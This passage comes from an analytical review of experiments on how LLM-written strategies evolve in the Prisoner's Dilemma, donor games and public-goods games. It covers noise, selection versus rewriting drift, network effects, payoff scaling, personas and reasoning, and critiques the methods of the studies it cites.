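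With noise, self-critique affected the original models and the Chinese models differently. In balanced populations, it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's aggressive share from 15 to 37 percent but lowered Qwen's from 44 to 29 percent. For the Chinese models, it lowered the share or left it unchanged from both starting populations. The general warning that self-critique favours aggression is therefore too broad.

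### Why noise helps aggression

Always Defect and Tit for Tat are enough to show how mistakes help an aggressive player. The table gives their long-run payoffs per round and the chance, calculated from those payoffs, that Always Defect takes over a population of 12.

| | No noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat against itself | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| Tit for Tat against Always Defect | 1.00 | 1.20 |
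| Always Defect against Tit for Tat | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Always Defect against itself | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| Always Defect takes over from 4 players | 1% | 17% |
| Always Defect takes over from 8 players | 20% | 54% |

Noise hurts the cooperators, who answer accidental defections with deliberate ones, and helps the defectors. A defector cooperates by accident in one round out of ten, and Tit for Tat usually cooperates in response in the next round. Tit for Tat also sometimes cooperates with a defector by accident, which adds to the defector's payoff. The advantage of cooperating with one's own kind therefore shrinks, and luck has more influence on who takes over.

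Noise also lowers payoffs when the language models' cooperative strategies play each other. In matches between ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies under the default prompt, noise reduced the payoff from 3.00 points a round to 2.62. Flipped moves alone would have reduced it to 2.89 if both players had kept intending to cooperate, so retaliation accounts for most of the fall. The payoff for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies fell from 2.99 to 2.07, below the 2.25 that two Tit for Tat players earn with noise.

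Claude's result implies that at most about 42 percent of rounds ended in mutual defection, rather than the roughly half that Willis and colleagues infer from it. Their estimate would be right if all the remaining rounds had ended in mutual cooperation. But with 10 percent noise, at least 18 percent of rounds must end with one player cooperating and the other defecting, whatever the players intend.

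They argue that aggression rises because noise can mask it. With noise, a defection after a long run of cooperation is no longer certain to be deliberate, so a player has less reason to retaliate and an opponent can get away with defecting now and then. The results for ChatGPT-4o's Prose strategies are consistent with this, since noise raised aggressive strategies' payoff against cooperative opponents from 2.29 to 2.53. With self-critique, noise lowered that payoff from 2.57 to 2.47, yet aggression took over more often. In that case, the losses on the cooperative side seem to matter more than masking.

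Qwen3-Max's default strategies may be a clearer case of excessive forgiveness. With noise, aggressive strategies took over in 44 percent of runs from the balanced start and 77 percent from the mostly aggressive one, far above the 17 and 54 percent calculated for Always Defect against Tit for Tat. Zúñiga Bolívar had the models write separate strategies for noisy matches, so Qwen's cooperators were probably no longer playing Tit for Tat. If they had been less forgiving than Tit for Tat, they would have slid into mutual defection and earned about as much as the aggressive players, who would then have taken over in about 33 and 67 percent of runs. The actual rates were well above these, which suggests that the aggressive strategies exploited the cooperators. Because the models wrote separate strategies, comparing matches with and without noise does not isolate the effect of the mistakes.

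Noise does not always favour aggression. Under ChatGPT-4o's default prompt, aggression took over from the mostly aggressive start in 66 percent of runs without noise and 59 percent with it. The difference could be chance, but the payoffs may also explain it. With noise, a cooperative strategy earned 1.69 points against an aggressive one, while a second aggressive strategy earned 1.52, so aggression was no longer the best reply to itself.

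Both follow-up studies measure sensitivity to noise by how much cooperation's share of takeovers falls. This can be misleading, because a shift between cooperative and neutral counts as a change. For ChatGPT-4o under the Prose prompt, cooperation's share rose from 38 to 41 percent with noise, which suggests that noise helped cooperation slightly. But aggression's share rose more, from 13 to 23 percent, and the neutral share fell from 49 to 36 percent.

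### What assigned attitudes leave out

Because the researchers assign the attitudes, the results show how well a model follows an instruction to be aggressive or cooperative, not which attitude it would adopt if told only to score well. The neutral instruction comes closest to testing that, and neutral strategies mostly cooperated. Willis and colleagues suggest that training models to reflect human values may have made them cooperative by default, or that the models may treat the neutral and cooperative instructions as the same in this game.

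Selection copies attitudes rather than particular strategies, so an excellent aggressive strategy cannot displace a poor aggressive one. Willis and colleagues chose this design to measure the typical result of a prompt. But real users would have reason to copy the strategy that had worked, and the best aggressive strategy may do much better than the average one.

The 25 strategies are a sample of those the model could write. Running a Moran process 500 times instead of 100 gives a more precise result for one set of strategies, but a second set from the same model and prompt might give a different result. None of the three studies generated several sets to measure this variation, so the standard errors understate the uncertainty about a model.

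Other designs leave less to luck than a population of 12 does. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) had the model Kimi-K2 write programs with cooperative, deceptive or purely payoff-maximising aims. It then used replicator dynamics, which involves no random copying. Each type's share grows or shrinks according to how its payoff compares with the average. Starting from equal shares, the cooperative type did well in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers suggest that strategies like Tit for Tat are cooperative and easy to program, and note that the Coin Game is harder to program for because it requires reasoning about space and time. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used much larger populations.

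Each population in the Moran simulations also contained strategies from only one model under one style of prompt, so Claude's cooperative strategies, for example, never played against Gemini's aggressive ones. A strategy that does well against others from the same model may do better or worse in a mixed population, especially under noise, where success depends on how much the other players forgive.

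## Experiments in which strategies are rewritten from one generation to the next

Selection among fixed types, such as the attitudes in the simulations of Willis and colleagues, can only change how common each type is. When a language model rewrites strategies between generations, new ones can appear. Cooperation may then rise because cooperative strategies score higher and leave more descendants, or because the model tends to make strategies more cooperative whenever it rewrites them, regardless of their scores.

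### Separating selection from rewriting

The second cause can be called rewriting drift. It can push a population the same way in every generation, unlike neutral drift, which comes from chance and has no preferred direction.

Suppose that half of the players survive each generation and a model writes strategies for their replacements. Let M be the average cooperation rate of the whole population, S that of the survivors and N that of the newcomers. The next generation's average is (S + N)/2, so cooperation changes by

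(S − M) + (N − S)/2.

The first term is the effect of selection and the second is the effect of rewriting. If the population and the survivors both cooperate 50 percent of the time and the newcomers 60 percent, cooperation rises to 55 percent with no effect from selection. If the survivors instead cooperate 47 percent of the time, selection lowers cooperation, but rewriting raises it by more, and the overall rate still rises to 53.5 percent.

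This calculation requires cooperation rates measured against the same opponents. A conditional cooperator cooperates more when its opponents do, so its rate can rise between generations even if its strategy stays the same.

Rewriting can also include learning, because the prompt often tells the model how earlier strategies fared. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* found that programs can change considerably without selection. In an experiment before its evolutionary analysis, pairs of Kimi-K2 agents wrote programs, played ten rounds, read each other's code and wrote again, for ten cycles. No agent could be eliminated, but the Prisoner's Dilemma programs still became steadily simpler as the agents dropped code for analysing the opponent's program and settled on variants of Tit for Tat. Programs for the Coin Game became more complex over most of the same period. GPT-4o, acting as a judge,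 classified only 9.9 percent of the programs written after the first cycle as developed independently of the opponent's previous program. If the experiment had included selection, these trends might have been attributed to it.

The most direct control keeps the rewriting but chooses the survivors at random. Any steady trend then comes from rewriting, and the difference from ordinary runs shows what selection adds. The prompts in this control should omit or shuffle the scores, because a model that can see them may favour the advice of high scorers, which would restore selection. A second control selects by score but copies the winners unchanged, which shows what selection can achieve with the starting strategies alone. A simulated-market experiment, described later with the negotiation and pricing competitions, includes a control without selection.

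### A society built on reputation

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) encountered this problem in an early experiment with a related game, described in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Twelve agents, all running on the same model, each start with 10 units of a resource. In every round they form pairs, and one member of each pair, the donor, chooses how much of its resources to give up. The recipient gets twice that amount, and the two swap roles for the next round.

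After 12 rounds, the six agents with the most resources survive and keep their strategies. Six new agents get the survivors' strategies and scores, with the instruction "Modify this advice to create your own strategy". This continues for ten generations. An agent that is the recipient in the last round has an advantage, so Vallinder and Hughes ran the game twice in each generation to give every agent that advantage once.

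The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma supports cooperation through direct reciprocity, because a player who defects will meet the same opponent again. The donor game needs indirect reciprocity, in which third parties who know the donor's reputation reward giving. If a donor gives up c and the recipient gains b, Tit for Tat resists Always Defect when wb is at least c, where w is the continuation probability. Donors who give only to recipients with a good record resist free riders when qb exceeds c, where q is the probability of knowing the recipient's record. Since the game doubles every donation, b = 2c and q has to exceed 1/2.

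Reputation has the same weakness as Tit for Tat, because agents who give to everybody can spread by neutral drift and let free riders in. Stable norms solve this by treating a refusal to give to a free rider as justified, which requires the donor to know whom the recipient refused. Vallinder and Hughes therefore showed each donor what the recipient gave in the previous round, what that recipient's partner had given the round before, and so on for up to three steps.

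The paper states that no two agents met twice. This is impossible in a 12-round game, because agents who alternate roles have only six possible partners each. But the prompt gave donors no record of their own past encounters, so direct reciprocity could have had little effect.

Donated resources grow from round to round, so the final scores exaggerate differences in generosity. The table gives the average result if every agent donates the same share in every round.

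| Share donated | Average resources after 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 6% | 14 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Vallinder and Hughes ran each model five times. In a short conference version (2025), they plot the runs on scales that extend to 6,000 units for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 600 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 40 for GPT-4o. In each model's best run, the average donation rose by 4.35 percent per generation for Claude and 1.23 percent for Gemini, and fell by 1.65 percent for GPT-4o. Resources declined in all five GPT-4o runs, and several Gemini runs improved before collapsing.

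Claude did not always succeed either, building cooperation in three of five runs. The average donation in the first generation was 50, 53 and 54 percent in the successful runs and 44 and 47 percent in the others, so Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs a minimum of initial generosity. But even if initial generosity made no difference, the two failures would be the two least generous societies one time in ten. A run with Claude cost about $10, so further runs could test the idea cheaply.

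The printed strategies show how the societies diverged. One from Claude's tenth generation begins "Start with a 62% donation". It then donates a weighted average of the donations the agent has seen, plus 19 percentage points, up to a cap of 89 percent. If every agent followed this rule, donations would reach the cap within a few rounds. A typical first-generation GPT-4o strategy opened with a 20 percent donation, but one from the tenth generation begins "Start with a 6% donation if no prior information is available". It donates more after seeing a donation above 50 percent and less after seeing one below 25 percent, always staying between 6 and 42 percent. If every agent followed this rule, none would ever see a donation above 50 percent, so they would all keep donating 6 percent.

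Claude's strategy also includes an instruction to raise donations in the final 14 percent of rounds, but agents could not apply it because they did not know how long the game would last. The instruction had no effect on play for selection to favour, so at least some of the growing complexity that Vallinder and Hughes describe must have come from rewriting.

The same may be true of the growing generosity. A donor gives up resources immediately, so selection should favour stinginess unless other agents reward generosity. In Claude's best run, selection favoured increasingly generous agents in six generations, compared with two in GPT-4o's best run. Vallinder and Hughes called this effect "quite weak" in the 2024 paper, but in the 2025 version they reported without that qualification that more generous Claude agents were more likely to survive. Claude's newcomers were also often more generous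 than the survivors who advised them, and GPT-4o's were often less generous, as rewriting drift would produce. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility and suggest that later work test it by comparing the newcomers' strategies against a fixed background population. The two failed Claude runs suggest that any drift towards generosity depends on the advice the newcomers receive.

When donors saw only the recipient's last donation, without information about earlier partners, cooperation grew less in Claude's societies and Gemini's small gains disappeared. Changing the multiplier on donations from 2 to 1.5 or 3 did not change the pattern.

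In a second version of the game, a donor could also punish, spending some of its resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude's average resources rose substantially, and more of its runs succeeded. Its agents punished in only 0.06 percent of encounters, a handful of times across all five runs, so punishment itself is unlikely to explain the improvement. The prompt's warning that others might punish could have encouraged generosity, or the better results could reflect the large variation between runs. Gemini's average resources fell because its agents punished in 14.29 percent of encounters, and each punishment made both sides poorer. GPT-4o's average changed little.

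### Programs rewritten against past winners

A model can also rewrite programs, so researchers can replay any two versions against the same opponents. *Code Driven Game Theoretic Evolution of LLM Agents as Holistic Strategy Generators*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning, uses this approach. A language model first writes a Python program that can play a whole match on its own. The program competes in a tournament against a "Hall of Fame", an archive of strong programs that changes as better ones appear. The model then analyses the results and writes a new version intended to score higher, and the cycle repeats.

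With five different models and several random seeds, this process consistently produced cooperative programs that outperformed standard reciprocal ones, the family that includes Tit for Tat. It also produced deceptive programs, which hide their strategy, induce the opponent to cooperate and then exploit it. The paper concludes that the process works regardless of the model. This does not show that rewriting makes a population more cooperative, since the process produced both kinds of program.

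The score a deceptive program earns depends on which programs are in the archive. A program that defects against Tit for Two Tats in every other round, as TESTER could, averages 4 points a round and leaves its opponent with 1.5. In Axelrod's simulation, HARRINGTON died out after the programs it exploited did. An archive of past winners can keep exploitable programs as opponents, so deception may last longer there. Testing the final programs against one another without the archive would show whether they still depend on exploitable opponents.

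The rule for admitting programs to the archive also matters. *PolicyEvolve* (2025) describes a similar loop in more detail, for other multiplayer games. Its language model writes a program, fixes any bugs and tests the program against randomly drawn members of a pool of past winners. Pool members are ranked by Elo, a rating based on wins and losses, and the model analyses its defeats before trying again. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this ranking would favour Always Defect over Tit for Tat, because Always Defect never scores less than its opponent in a match and Tit for Tat never scores more.

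Comments in an evolved program can record what the model changed and the reason it gave. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) prints part of a roughly 500-line champion program for a team capture-the-flag game. Comments in the code describe how the model replaced fixed attacker and defender roles with roles that change during play. To find out whether the change helped, researchers would still have to undo it and replay the matches.

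Beating the classic reciprocal strategies is also a modest standard by now. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) trained strategies against more than 170 opponents without a language model, and all the trained strategies won standard tournaments against those opponents. Comparing the rewritten strategies with these would show what the language model's rewriting adds to an ordinary search.

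### Prompts that evolve in three languages

Strategies written in ordinary language can also evolve. In a forerunner, *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior* (2023), an agent's "gene" was a written description of a personality trait. A language model was prompted to choose a move that fit the trait and, separately, to rewrite the description as a mutation.

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, applied evolution to prompts on a larger scale. Fifty GPT-4o agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Each agent's strategy was a prompt in English, French or Hindi. The prompts were copied and mutated between generations, and the experiment ran for 100 generations.

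Cooperation persisted in every language and on every network, but its level and stability varied. It was highest on scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have many neighbours and most agents have few. It fluctuated sharply on complete networks, where everyone plays everyone, and on star networks, where all the other agents play only the central one. French-language populations were the most volatile, Hindi ones drifted towards defection, and English ones kept a balanced mix of strategies.

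The shapes of the star and complete networks may explain why they were unstable. In a star of 50 agents, the central agent plays in all 49 matches, so giving it a new prompt changes every match. In a complete network, a defector can play against every cooperator, as in the mixed populations whose cycles García and van Veelen studied, whereas cooperators on sparser networks can play mostly with one another.

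The paper also reports that more cooperative agents had higher fitness on most networks, though not on complete or star networks, and that the strength of this relationship varied by language. This helps separate the effects of selection and mutation, because selection raises cooperation when cooperators have higher fitness and leave more copies. If cooperators also had higher fitness in the Hindi populations that drifted towards defection, mutation must have lowered cooperation by more than selection raised it. Comparing each prompt with its mutated copy against fixed opponents would show whether mutation had this effect.

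Language could also affect how GPT-4o follows a given prompt, apart from how the prompt evolves. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) studies language differences without evolution. Translating the evolved Hindi prompts into English and replaying the matches would help distinguish a change in strategy from a change in how the model responds to the language.

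The effect of networks may also depend on evolution. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024) found that models cooperated more when any agent could meet any other than on fixed networks, whereas people do the opposite. The agents in that experiment played repeatedly within a fixed structure. Under selection, a network can also affect cooperation by letting cooperative neighbours raise one another's fitness.

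### Networks with an imposed update rule

In some simulations, a formula almost entirely determines how strategies evolve, and the language model adds little. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), the model always chose the move that matched an agent's assigned strategy, and a fixed imitation rule determined which strategies spread.

A more elaborate case comes from de Curtò and de Zarzà, in *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination* (2026). Their model gives advice, but it writes no strategies, and no agent dies or leaves descendants. Each of 40 agents has a propensity to cooperate, a number σ between 0 and 1 that starts at about 0.55 on average. In each of 50 steps, an agent chooses one move and plays it against all of its neighbours. Llama 3.3 70B recommends cooperation or defection and states its confidence, a second prompt has the model criticise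 the recommendation, and a fixed formula combines the two answers. The propensity then changes according to

new σ = (1 − γ)σ + γ(0.40 × social + 0.35 × payoff + 0.25 × advice),

where γ is the agent's learning rate, 0.15 on average. The social term pulls an agent towards its neighbours' average propensity if they have earned more. The payoff term depends on the agent's points per neighbour, and the advice term on the model's recommendation and how much the agent trusts it.

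The model has more influence on current moves than on the evolution of strategies. For an agent with a propensity of 0.55 and the average trust of 0.35, a recommendation to cooperate made with a confidence of 0.7 raises the chance of cooperating in that step from 55 to 66 percent, but it raises the lasting propensity by only 0.4 percentage points. The sensitivity tests fit this calculation. Changing the weight of the advice term from 0.05 to 0.45 altered final cooperation by less than 10 percent. Raising average trust, which also affects current moves, from 0.10 to 0.65 increased final cooperation from 49 to 83 percent.

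The imposed rule is itself biased towards cooperation. The table gives the value towards which the payoff term pulls an agent's propensity if all its matches have the same outcome.

| Outcome for the agent | Points per neighbour | Target propensity |
|---|---|---|
| It exploits its neighbours | 5 | 0.92 |
| Everyone cooperates | 3 | 0.69 |
| Everyone defects | 1 | 0.31 |
| Its neighbours exploit it | 0 | 0.17 |

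The payoff term thus moves a successful defector towards cooperation, the opposite of what selection would do. Imitation alone, without the payoff and advice terms, produced 11 percent cooperation in the last ten steps, compared with about 60 percent under the full rule. Random moves produced 49 percent, and a simple learning program with no language model reached 73 percent.

De Curtò and de Zarzà base their conclusion that the evolutionary rule is essential mainly on a comparison with agents that follow the model's advice alone. But over ten random seeds, final cooperation was 61 percent with the full rule and 60 percent with advice alone, a difference well within chance. Cooperation peaked higher under the full rule, at 82 percent compared with 70, and fluctuated more. The two rules also differ in how fast agents learn. With a confidence of 0.7, the advice-only rule moves an agent 70 percent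 of the way to the recommended behaviour in one step, while the advice term in the full rule moves it less than 1 percent of the way. Agents that followed advice alone soon became unconditional cooperators or defectors, perhaps as much because of these large steps as because of the missing evolutionary terms.

To test the agents' resilience, De Curtò and de Zarzà reset the propensity of six of the 40 agents to zero at step 30. On a small-world network, where most links join near neighbours and a few reach further, cooperation fell to 45 percent and took eight steps to recover. Another run with the same settings recovered in one step, so recovery time is an unreliable measure. With advice alone, cooperation dipped only from 55 to 50 percent and returned to 52.5 percent within two steps. They treat this as a failure to respond, but it could equally be resistance to the disturbance.

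Before the reset, cooperation was about 68 percent on all three networks. Over the last ten steps it averaged 60 percent on the small-world network, 55 percent on the random one and 46 percent on the scale-free one. The scale-free network thus had the least cooperation, whereas in the GPT-4o experiment scale-free networks had the most. This ranking is uncertain because each network was run only once, but the update rule may explain the difference. Its social term compares total points, and on the scale-free network an agent's total depended almost entirely on its number of neighbours (correlation 0.99). Agents therefore imitated well-connected neighbours, whether or not those neighbours owed their success to cooperating.

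The choice of language model still made a large difference. With the same rule and small-world network, final cooperation was 60 percent with Llama 3.3 70B and 57 percent with Hermes 4 70B, but 34 percent with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3-235B. The cleanest test of the model's contribution would remove only the advice and keep the social and payoff terms, but none of the comparisons without a language model does this. The run with average trust at 0.10 comes closest, and its 49 percent cooperation was no higher than that of agents moving at random.

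## Controlled tests of why models cooperate

In an evolutionary tournament, a player's opponents change as selection proceeds, so it is hard to tell whether a model cooperates because of its training, the incentives or the wording of the prompt. Controlled tests keep the population fixed and change one feature of the game or the prompt at a time.

### Payoff size and language

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, so that 3 points become 300, gives a player who wants as many points as possible no reason to play differently. Any change in a model's play is therefore a response to how the game is presented. Han and colleagues tested five commercial models for such changes, with each model playing copies of itself in ten-round games. They ran 10,000 games, using ten multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000 and prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. The prompt described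 a criminal interrogation, gave the outcomes as penalties and announced the number of rounds. It also told each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish".

The table gives each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales. The last two columns give the effect of the cooperative persona, measured as the cooperation rate under that persona minus the rate under the selfish one, in percentage points.

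| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Persona effect, no payoff above 1 | Persona effect, larger payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Every model's cooperation rate varied by more than chance would explain. The largest changes came at the small multipliers, and the models showed no common pattern at multipliers above 1. Because their rates often moved in opposite directions, the average over all five models varied by only 15 points, less than the range for three of them.

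In the persona tests with small payoffs, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish. Qwen and Grok did so at every payoff scale. Han and colleagues do not claim to know why. The models may sometimes have read the penalties as points to be won. A player's penalty is 6 if both defect, 2 if both cooperate, 10 if it alone cooperates and 0 if it alone defects. If these numbers are read as points, cooperating is the selfish move, because it earns 10 instead of 6 against a defector and 2 instead of 0 against a cooperator. The Arabic and Chinese prompts make this mistake easier because they list penalties but ask the player to maximise its reward. Those two languages cannot account for all of Qwen's reversal of 91 percentage points, because a complete reversal in both would contribute only 40 percentage points to the average. The models might also have taken a "cooperative" suspect to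 be one who helps the police. Stating the outcomes as points gained, with no crime story, would test both explanations.

Within each model, the range of cooperation rates across scales was about twice as wide in some languages as in others, and four of the five models were most sensitive to the scale in English. The most cooperative language differed from model to model. The drift towards defection in the Hindi populations of GPT-4o agents may therefore be specific to that model rather than a general effect of Hindi prompts.

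For selection itself, the importance of scale depends on the update rule. In a Moran process with fitness equal to payoff, a common multiplier cancels out. Han and colleagues' theoretical comparison instead used Fermi imitation, in which a player copies another with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where Δ is the other player's advantage in payoff and β is the strength of selection. With β at 0.1, an advantage of 2 points gives a 55 percent chance of copying. Multiplying all payoffs by ten raises it to 88 percent. In their simulations of four classic strategies, larger payoffs therefore helped Always Defect to take over, whereas the language models, taken together, played less like Always Defect as payoffs grew. This contrast compares selection among strategies with models that never faced selection, so it does not show that the models would resist it. But rescaling the payoffs in an evolutionary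 tournament could change both the strength of selection and the way the models play. The second effect could also arise within a single run of Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, where resources can grow from 10 units to thousands.

### Recognising strategies from play

Two models with the same cooperation rate may follow different strategies. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) tried to identify these strategies with classifiers. They generated artificial matches played by Always Cooperate, Always Defect, Tit for Tat and Win-Stay Lose-Shift, some with 5 percent noise, and trained several kinds of classifier to name the strategy from the moves. They then applied the best classifier to games played by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in English and Vietnamese. They report that the models shifted towards defection near the end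 of a game, and that changing the language sometimes mattered as much as changing the model.

Their description of the game is inconsistent. It presents the numbers as payoffs, which would make the move they call cooperation the selfish one. Han and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, later treated the same numbers as penalties, which fits the labels. The matrix printed for the smallest scale also swaps the two outcomes in which the players choose different moves. This may be only a misprint, but if the models saw that matrix, they were not playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the comparison between scales would be meaningless.

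A more basic problem is that the classifier gives every player one of four labels, even a player that follows none of the four strategies. Han and colleagues checked for this by first looking for records of play that fit a strategy exactly. With the larger payoffs, 54 percent of Qwen's records fit exactly one of the four strategies, but under 4 percent of Claude's did. Some records fit several, because Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat and Win-Stay Lose-Shift would all produce ten rounds of mutual cooperation. Others fit none, and these made up about 95 percent of the records labelled Tit for Tat and 97 percent of those labelled Win-Stay Lose-Shift. The classifier's 98.5 percent accuracy on artificial matches is little evidence of its accuracy in such cases, so a Tit for Tat label is a poor reason to assume that a model can resist invasion as Tit for Tat can.

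Conditional response profiles describe how a player responds to previous moves without classifying it as a named strategy. Han and colleagues used them to compare the effect of a partner's last move with the effect of a player's own. For Tit for Tat, the partner's move changes the cooperation rate by 100 percentage points and the player's own move has no effect. In all five models, the player's own move had the larger effect, and Qwen cooperated slightly less often after its partner had cooperated than after its partner had defected. The same calculation for Payne and Alloui-Cros's ordinary tournament with a 10 percent chance of ending gives the opposite ranking. For both GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the partner's move changed the cooperation rate by 54 points, and the model's own move changed it by 36 or 37.

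The personas may explain much of this contrast. If one player always cooperates because of its persona and another always defects because of its own, a player's last move perfectly predicts its next one in their combined record, even though neither is responding to its own last move. Han and colleagues combined games with both personas, so their result may partly reflect the persona instructions. Calculating the effects separately for each persona would help show whether it does.

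### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared repetition with three other ways to make cooperation worthwhile. They used the same models throughout: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told every player to maximise its own points and left the names of the games and moves out of the prompts.

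In the single-round games, nearly all the models defected nearly all the time. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues then added one support at a time:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see the new partner's recent record. A longer version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
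- **Mediation.** Players may let a mediator with a published plan choose their moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator can cooperate if both players delegate and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Refusing to delegate then gains nothing.
- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments that depend on their moves.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. The Prisoner's Dilemma they played had payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose a contract makes each player give the other 2 points if the other cooperates. A player then earns 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so cooperating is always better.

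Mediation and contracts need something outside the players to carry out the mediator's moves or collect the payments. Repetition and reputation need no outside enforcement, but reputation does need a reliable record of how players treated others, which Axelrod's version of the game excluded.

With these payoffs, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, so the share of cooperative moves equals the average payoff minus 1. An average of 1.77 means 77 percent cooperation.

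| Support in the Prisoner's Dilemma | External enforcement | Average payoff, all models equally common | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (single round) | No | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Repetition | No | 1.77 | 1.98 |
| Reputation, partner's record | No | 1.41 | Not tested |
| Reputation, longer record | No | 1.36 | Not tested |
| Mediation | Yes | 1.83 | 2.00 |
| Contracts | Yes | 1.84 | 2.00 |

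In the Prisoner's Dilemma, repetition did almost as well as the two supports that need enforcement. It did much worse in a three-player public goods game, in which players contribute to a pool that benefits everyone. The average payoffs in that game imply cooperation rates of 33 percent with repetition and 88 percent with contracts. Repetition may therefore not work as well in larger groups as it does in two-player tournaments.

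Cooperation also depends on keeping the same partner. When partners changed, cooperation fell from 77 percent to about 40 percent, even though players could see each other's records. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. Showing players the longer record did not help. Vallinder and Hughes, by contrast, found that information about earlier partners increased cooperation in Claude's societies. Claude's agents inherited strategies, so they could have acquired a shared rule for using the information, while the players in *CoopEval* had to interpret it on their own.

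Tewolde and colleagues calculated the effects of selection from each model's scores against every other, starting with equal shares and running 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics. Selection removed the little cooperation there was in single rounds, but raised cooperation from 77 to 98 percent in repeated games. They did not apply selection to the reputation games, because scores in those games cannot be reduced to a table of pairings, so their finding that selection strengthens cooperation does not cover changing partners. Their theory shows that universal defection remains an equilibrium under every support for cooperation, so a population that began with mostly defectors might keep defecting.

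### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to reason at length before answering contributed less to a public good than models without that training. Seven copies of one model played for 15 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group whose members could not. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. If all seven players joined the same group, each contributed token returned 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.23 to the contributor.

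The four models without reasoning training contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens a round on average, while OpenAI's reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. o1-mini contributed the least, and its players gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69 percent of cases. People averaged 18.3 in the earlier experiment on which this one was based. Unlike people, all the models used rewards more often than punishments.

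The comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models differed in many other ways. The researchers tested only o3-mini at several levels of reasoning effort, and its contributions rose from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high setting had only one run, so the trend is uncertain, but it runs counter to the paper's general conclusion. All of these models are now several generations old.

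*CoopEval* provides a closer comparison because it tests Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the two versions averaged 1.772 and 1.771 points a round. In single rounds, both almost always defected, as did the Qwen model without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that newer models may all have learned from examples of reasoning, whether or not they reason at length when they answer. The prompts also differed, since Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their models no goal, while *CoopEval* told its models to maximise their own points. An explicit goal may remove a difference between models with and without reasoning that appears when they have to choose their own goal.

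Newer models do not follow a single trend either. Affonso found less cooperation in OpenAI's later small model and more in Google's, so it would be too early to predict that selection will produce more defection as models improve at reasoning.

### Play that does not follow the incentives

Some early models cooperated even when defecting would have scored higher. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, all long superseded, against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Defecting scores higher in every round against such an opponent, because its moves do not depend on what the other player does. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 nevertheless usually began by cooperating. They then behaved somewhat like Grim Trigger against hostile opponents and more like Always Cooperate against more cooperative ones. For Llama 2, this change was abrupt and came once the opponent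 defected less than 30 percent of the time. Llama 3 instead exploited its opponents unless they always cooperated. The models were not told that the opponent was random, and may have cooperated to influence it.

That excuse does not apply to a later study, *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which gave each of six players 40 units and ten rounds in which to contribute to a shared pool. If the pool fell short of 120, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's remaining units with a stated probability p. If the players contribute equally to reach the target, each keeps 20 units for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) units on average, so reaching the target is better for the group only when p is above one-half.

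Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk. When the risk was zero and the money protected nothing, Claude Haiku 4.5 still gave 20.9 units, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 20.0, Qwen3-235B 18.0 and Grok 4.20 37.4, while GPT-5.6 Luna gave none. Replacing moral wording with neutral terms made little difference. Telling each model that only its own final payoff mattered reduced Claude's contribution to 0.3 units, Gemini's to 1.4 and Qwen's to 4.8, but barely affected Grok's.

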